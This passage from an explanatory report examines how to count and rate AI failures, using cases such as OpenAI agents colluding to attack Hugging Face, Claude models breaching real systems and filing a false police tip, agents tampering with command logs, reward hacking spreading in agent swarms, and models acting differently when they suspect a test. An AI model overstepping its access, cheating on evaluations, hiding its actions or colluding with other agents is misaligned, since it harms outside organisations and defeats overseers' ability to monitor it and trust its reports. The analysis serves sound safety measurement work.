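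The best-matched comparison in the paper uses figures from OpenAI alone. Between 2024 and 2025, the company's moderation actions and related reports grew 5.1-fold and daily messages grew 5.8-fold. The number of actions and reports per message therefore fell by only about 12%, compared with an average fall of 56% a year in the combined index. Even the 12% fall is hard to interpret, because moderation figures rise when a company gets better at detecting abuse, and they include harm that it prevented.

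Trout and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They call the incident index the weaker of the two, point out that three yearly values can't establish a statistically significant trend, and claim only that use has grown much faster than recorded incidents. That claim is well supported, but we can infer little from it about self-harm, because the index also counts copyright lawsuits and a chatbot could easily become safer in general while giving worse advice to people in crisis.

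### What to compare a chatbot with

Many people who use chatbots would die by suicide whether or not chatbots existed. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and, without it, 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year. Then 10,000 of its users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have talked to it shortly before. These deaths can help identify conversations to investigate, but counting them can't show how many the chatbot caused.

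Developers, health services and regulators each need a different comparison.

A developer choosing between two versions of a model can compare them by assigning users to each at random. The two groups should then be equally troubled on average, so a difference in harmful replies probably comes from the model. OpenAI made such comparisons before releasing GPT-5.1, but they were too small to give a clear answer on self-harm.

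A health service deciding whether to recommend a chatbot could compare it with trained helpline staff. Both would reply to the same messages, and clinicians would grade the replies without knowing which ones came from the chatbot. This would give a human rate of undesired replies, which nobody has for OpenAI's tests. A chatbot that failed 8% of the time would be worse than staff who failed 2% of the time, but better than staff who failed 15% of the time.

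A regulator considering a restriction needs to know what people would do without the chatbot. For those who would tell nobody, there are no human replies to grade, so the comparison has to use what happened to people afterwards.

An estimate of harm from chatbots also has to include the harm they prevent, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. Suppose a chatbot gives a bad reply in 8% of a million conversations with people at risk. If one bad reply in 1,000 leads to an act of self-harm that wouldn't otherwise have happened, the chatbot causes 80 such acts. If one good reply in 5,000 prevents such an act, it prevents 184, so there are 104 fewer overall. If 20% of replies were bad, it would cause 200 and prevent 160, so there would be 40 more.

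The figures of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 5,000 are invented, and no published figures can replace them. To find the real ones, researchers would have to follow people after their conversations, with their consent, and compare those who got different replies or had no access to a chatbot. Such a study would need a very large sample because serious self-harm is rare, and researchers couldn't ethically give anyone a reply they knew to be dangerous. They could instead offer some people a safer version earlier than others, or compare outcomes before and after a major update.

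## Counting failures of AI agents

It is often unclear where one AI agent failure ends and the next begins, because an agent may work for days, start helper agents or exchange messages with other agents. An extreme case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using agents that were supposed to work separately on set exercises. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research group that evaluates AI systems, and OpenAI gave it access to the agents' records. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

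| Unit | Count | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 1 | How often do a developer's agents break into another organisation? |
| Agent that took part | About 700 | How ready were the agents to join an attack? |
| Agent in contact with others | About 1,200 | How badly did the isolation fail? |
| Hugging Face server process on which agents ran code | 41 | How much did Hugging Face have to check and repair? |
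| Private code repository downloaded | 4 | How much code did the agents take? |

The last two counts come from OpenAI's technical report on the break-in.

A yearly total should count the break-in once. The 700 agents shared a message board and stolen credentials, so their failures were far from independent. Counting each agent separately would add 700 incidents to the AI Incident Database, almost twice the 362 it has for all of 2025. But an engineer trying to fix the model needs the number of agents, because the event count would still be one if a single agent had attacked and the others had refused.

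Counting events requires deciding where each one starts and stops. In late May, other OpenAI agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July attack, so it should probably count as a separate event.

The choice of unit can also reverse a comparison between companies. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. Three were single runs, and the fourth was four runs against the same target, for a total of seven. If these and the July break-in were the only cases, Anthropic would have more incidents than OpenAI (four to one) but far fewer runs (seven to about 700). The OECD monitor gives a third count, because a single entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers access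 to three organisations' systems. The tens of thousands of agent incidents that Axios reported in September are also hard to interpret without knowing what the companies counted as one incident.

### Runs, tasks, actions and hours

The participation rate in the Hugging Face attack also depends on the denominator. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents but withheld the exact number. If it launched 30,000, about 2.3% took part. Of the 1,200 that used the message board, 58% took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, METR found that over 90% took part.

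The 90% is the best estimate of what these agents did when they had the chance, while the 2.3% would be more useful to someone planning a similar test. Neither figure applies to ordinary customers, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. Also, an estimated 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to break into in the required way, which gave many agents a reason to try to cheat.

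Suppose a company uses agents for 2,000 tasks in a month. Many tasks take several attempts, so there are 10,000 runs. In 200 runs, an agent meets a restriction it could get around. The agent gets around it in 10 of those runs, each on a different task.

| Denominator | Amount | Failures per 1,000 | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 1 million | 0.01 | A new version splits the same work into more steps |
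| Agent-hour | 5,000 | 2 | A faster model does the same work in less time |
| Run | 10,000 | 1 | Some runs last minutes and others days |
| Task | 2,000 | 5 | Some tasks need far more attempts than others |
| Run with an opportunity to fail | 200 | 50 | The company can't reliably tell which runs had one |

A customer paying for finished work would want the failure rate per task. Failures per agent-hour suits an agent that watches over a system continuously, but it makes faster agents look worse. If a new model does every task in half the time and fails just as often per task, its failures per agent-hour double. The number of actions is the easiest denominator to inflate, and hardly anyone outside the company can check it.

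Runs with an opportunity to fail are the best denominator for comparing two models, because the rate per run combines two different things:

failures per run = share of runs with an opportunity × share of those in which the agent fails

In the example, that is 2% × 5% = 0.1%. A company can halve the rate per run by training a better model or by keeping agents away from half of the restrictions they might get around. Customers benefit either way, but only better training would make the model safer in a new setting.

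Companies often count completions, which are single responses by a model. A run can contain hundreds of them. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions in Anthropic's monitoring, but behaved destructively 18% to 25% of the time in one test of coding work. The two figures cover different behaviour, and in the test the researchers had written the start of the model's response for it. The unit also matters because, if a run averaged 200 completions, a rate just under 0.01% per completion could mean a failure in almost 2% of runs.

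### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described actions Claude took on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic sorted the cases into four categories. Each category needs its own denominator because not every run has the opportunity for every kind of failure. For example, a run that never reaches a form can't submit one.

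| What Claude did | Runs to divide by |
|---|---|
| Used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Runs in which it came across such a flaw |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Runs in which it reached such a form |
| Got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee | Runs in which it met that kind of barrier |
| Used link-shortening services to get around limits on its page-fetching tool | Runs in which those limits blocked a page |

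Anthropic presents the cases as examples and as the ones it has found so far, and says they had minimal real-world impact. A set of examples is not a complete count of failures, so dividing it by the number of runs would not give a failure rate, even if the number of runs were known exactly.

Claude once sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. To judge how serious the failure was, an outsider would need to know how many of those pages had a form that Claude should have left alone. One false submission in 50 such pages would be alarming, but one in 5 million would be much less so. Claude submitted the tip on July 18, and the site marked it as spam. Anthropic told the police about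 it 81 days later, so a count of July's failures made in September would have missed it.

Anthropic has published more figures for its serious cases. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. For the four incidents in the September assessment, Anthropic reported how many transcripts (records of runs) it had searched.

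| Source of the count | Runs with a failure | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests of Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 runs | About 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's July search | 6 | 141,000 transcripts | About 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's later search | 7 | 481 million transcripts | About 1 in 69 million |

These rates differ mainly because they have different denominators. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so the model could have gone out of bounds in any of the 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for AISI's rate is about 10% to 36%. The 141,000 transcripts were hacking exercises in which Anthropic believed Claude could have got online, though this may not be true of all of them. The 481 million included many kinds of training and testing unrelated to hacking, so that figure measures how widely Anthropic looked and is a poor measure of exposure. AISI may also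 have counted milder behaviour, since Anthropic's cases all involved unauthorised access to somebody's systems.

Searches can miss failures. Anthropic's July search overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and one of them contained the fourth incident, from January. The later search found all four incidents again and nothing else as severe. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a search with a 47% chance of finding each incident would find all four about 5% of the time, and Anthropic already knew about the four when it ran the search.

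Agents can also tamper with the records. METR found that in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face case, the recorded command wasn't the one the agent had run. All the examples METR noticed were small trials of the technique, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to find.

AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. These sensible changes remove most of the opportunity for this kind of failure, so if Anthropic reports fewer cases next year, the drop may be weak evidence that its models have improved.

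### Reading test scores

Public test scores have a denominator, but it may not be the one a reader expects. In early December the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which gives the share of runs in which AI agents cheated on their tasks. The scores range from 0.8% to 62.8%, but the runs cover only 25 scenarios. If each scenario had the same number of runs, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The right-hand column gives the smallest number of scenarios that could produce each score, assuming equal runs per scenario.

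| Model | Runs with cheating | Fewest scenarios involved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 16 |

The differences among the top three models could come from one or two scenarios, and replacing those might change the order. The gap between the top three and the bottom two is much too large to come from so few scenarios. More runs of the same 25 scenarios would barely help settle the order of the top three, because of the design effect.

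Nor does the 0.8% show how often GPT-6.2 Astra cheats for its users, whose tasks may be quite different from Gray Swan's scenarios.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" with a more unusual denominator. It divides wrong answers by the total of wrong answers and refusals to guess, leaving out correct answers. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's rate at 59%, which means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it didn't answer correctly and declined to guess on the rest. A reader could easily take the figure to mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong.

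| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 18 |
| Declined to answer | 8 | 42 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 12% | 18% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 13% | 31% |

Model A has twice the hallucination rate of Model B but gives fewer wrong answers. Learning more facts can also raise the rate. If Model A learned the answers to six of the eight questions it had declined, it would have 86 right, 12 wrong and 2 declined. Its rate would rise from 60% to 86%, although it would make the same number of mistakes.

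The hallucination rate is a fair measure of what a model does when it doesn't know something, and is similar to the rate per opportunity for agents. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know what share of the model's answers are wrong.

### When agents copy each other

Tests of single agents can badly underestimate how often agents fail in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

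Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of cheating on its own initiative, and once one agent cheats, 94% of the others follow. In a team of 20, the chance that at least one agent starts is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Nearly the whole team then cheats, so on average about 17% of all agents would cheat, compared with 1% if agents were tested alone. The 17% is close to a worst case because it assumes that every agent sees the first cheat in time to copy it.

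The failures would also be unevenly spread, with none in 82% of teams and about 19 in each of the others. A thousand such agents amount to only 50 independent trials, one per team, so it is better to count the teams in which any agent cheated and report separately how far the cheating spread.

The Hugging Face case suggests that something similar happens outside experiments like Vaid's. About 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part in the attack when one of them confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files. METR found that the share then rose to over 90%, and attributes this partly to a general tendency to help other agents.

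### From tests to use

A failure too rare to appear in a test can become almost certain when millions of people use a product. If each run fails with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table uses a failure that happens once in a million runs.

| Runs | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
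| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |

If an agent fails about once in a million runs, a developer who tests 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of seeing no failures. By the rule of three, a test of that size with no failures shows only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 300 failures in a million runs.

The formula does not hold when runs fail together. Suppose the million runs consist of 1,000 groups of 1,000 agents that copy each other completely, and each group has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The expected number of failures is still one, but the chance of any failure drops from 63% to 0.1%, and if one agent fails, all 1,000 in its group fail. A long period without failures is therefore weaker evidence of safety for agents that work in groups.

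In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They estimated the probability that each test question would produce a bad response, instead of recording only whether it did. A question with a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions will almost always look safe when asked once, but the probability shows that it is riskier than most.

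They then looked at the riskiest questions in the sample. The more questions there are, the higher the top probability p tends to be, and it rises in a regular way. If p is converted to −ln(−ln p), the highest values increase roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions, so an analyst can extend the line. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in a million chance of a bad response, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. In this case −ln p falls by a third with each tenfold increase in questions, from 13.8 to 9.2. Continuing the pattern gives these forecasts:

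| Number of questions | Highest chance of a bad response |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |

A developer who had tested only 1,000 questions could therefore expect the first million to include one that leads to a failure about once in 15 tries. In practice, developers should fit the line to more than two points. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts of behaviour such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power worked for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested.

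The forecasts were checked against larger sets of test questions, not against a product in use. The method assumes that users' questions resemble the test questions. If users start doing something new, or attackers search for the worst questions, the forecast will be too low. The method also works one question at a time, which makes it harder to apply to an agent whose hundredth action depends on the previous 99.

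### Models that suspect a test

Forecasts also assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the runs it classifies as real and 0.1% of the runs it classifies as tests. If it classifies 90% of test runs as tests, its measured failure rate will be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%. If it classifies only 5% of real runs as tests, its failure rate in real use will be about 1.9%, more than six times as high.

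The bias can also go the other way, because a model may take more risks if it believes nothing is real. Anthropic rebuilt the situation in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models behaved this way only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to the real world.

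Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test isn't enough, because models don't put everything they compute into words, and what they do write can be misleading. Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly during the real attack that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic first concluded that Claude believed the targets were simulated, but later said that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's own account.

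A safer use of such tests is to find kinds of failure that nobody had thought of. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog presents staged cases of agents altering records and hiding code changes as concrete examples that developers can use to measure similar failures. One convincing example can show that a failure is possible, but estimating how often it happens requires logs from real use, including runs in which the safeguards stopped the agent.

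Many tests switch off safeguards. Anthropic estimates that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main hacking incidents, and that a different safeguard in its coding product would have blocked two of them. A test without safeguards can measure how the model behaves, but the harm to outsiders also depends on how often the safeguards fail.

### What an empty record shows

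No AI agent is known to have caused a catastrophe, and developers use the agents' record so far as evidence of safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) bases its assessment of sabotage risk partly on experience with earlier models. The news site SOFX reports that much of the company's confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 came from the model's similarity to others that were already widely used and had shown no worrying signs.

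This is evidence, but it mostly concerns frequent failures under familiar conditions. If agents have completed a billion runs without a catastrophe, the rule of three puts the rate below about 3 per billion runs. That limit would still allow about 30 catastrophes if agents completed 10 billion runs the next year. The limit also may not hold for newer models, because the record of a model that couldn't have caused a catastrophe is no evidence of what a more capable one would do with the same permissions.

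A record can also omit failures that nobody has discovered yet. When Anthropic published its February report, an early version of Opus 4.6 had already broken into outside systems during a test in January, but the company didn't discover this until more than six months later. Because it happened in a test, the case doesn't contradict the claim about models in wide use, but it shows that a serious failure can go unnoticed for months even at a company that keeps the transcripts.

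Near misses provide more data than catastrophes, but still not much. None of Anthropic's four hacking incidents ended in disaster. Even if 47% of such incidents did, there would be an 8% chance of seeing none in four, so the disaster rate could still be high. It is more useful to ask what stopped each incident from getting worse. In one of the four, an internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the case from earlier points, the model usually kept attacking, so the good outcome was probably luck.

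### What developers would have to publish

The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to log agent incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers. Good logs would supply the numerator of a failure rate. To calculate the rate, outsiders would also need to know how many runs could have failed and how well the company searched for failures. A company can measure how well its search works by planting artificial failures among its transcripts and counting how many it finds.

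Suppose a developer published these figures for one quarter:

| Figure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Runs with live internet access, all searched | 5 million |
| Planted failures that the search found | 40 of 50 |
| Real runs with a confirmed failure | 40 |
| Separate events those runs belonged to | 12 |

The search catches about 80% of failures, so the estimated rate is 40 ÷ 0.8 ÷ 5 million, or 10 per million runs. The uncertainty depends on the 12 events, not the 40 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 17 per million. It could be somewhat outside that range if the planted failures were easier to find than real ones.

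These four figures would be enough to calculate a basic rate. To compare two companies, outsiders would also need details like those that matter for Tesla's figures, such as the threshold for counting an incident and the amount of human supervision. They would need separate figures for tests and customers' work. The number of attempts that safeguards blocked would help them tell whether a model behaves well or is being stopped by its safeguards.

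Companies may object that run counts reveal too much about their business, which is presumably why OpenAI withheld the number of agents in the Hugging Face test. A range would often be enough. If OpenAI had said only that it launched between 20,000 and 40,000 agents, outsiders could have calculated that between 1.8% and 3.5% of them joined the attack.
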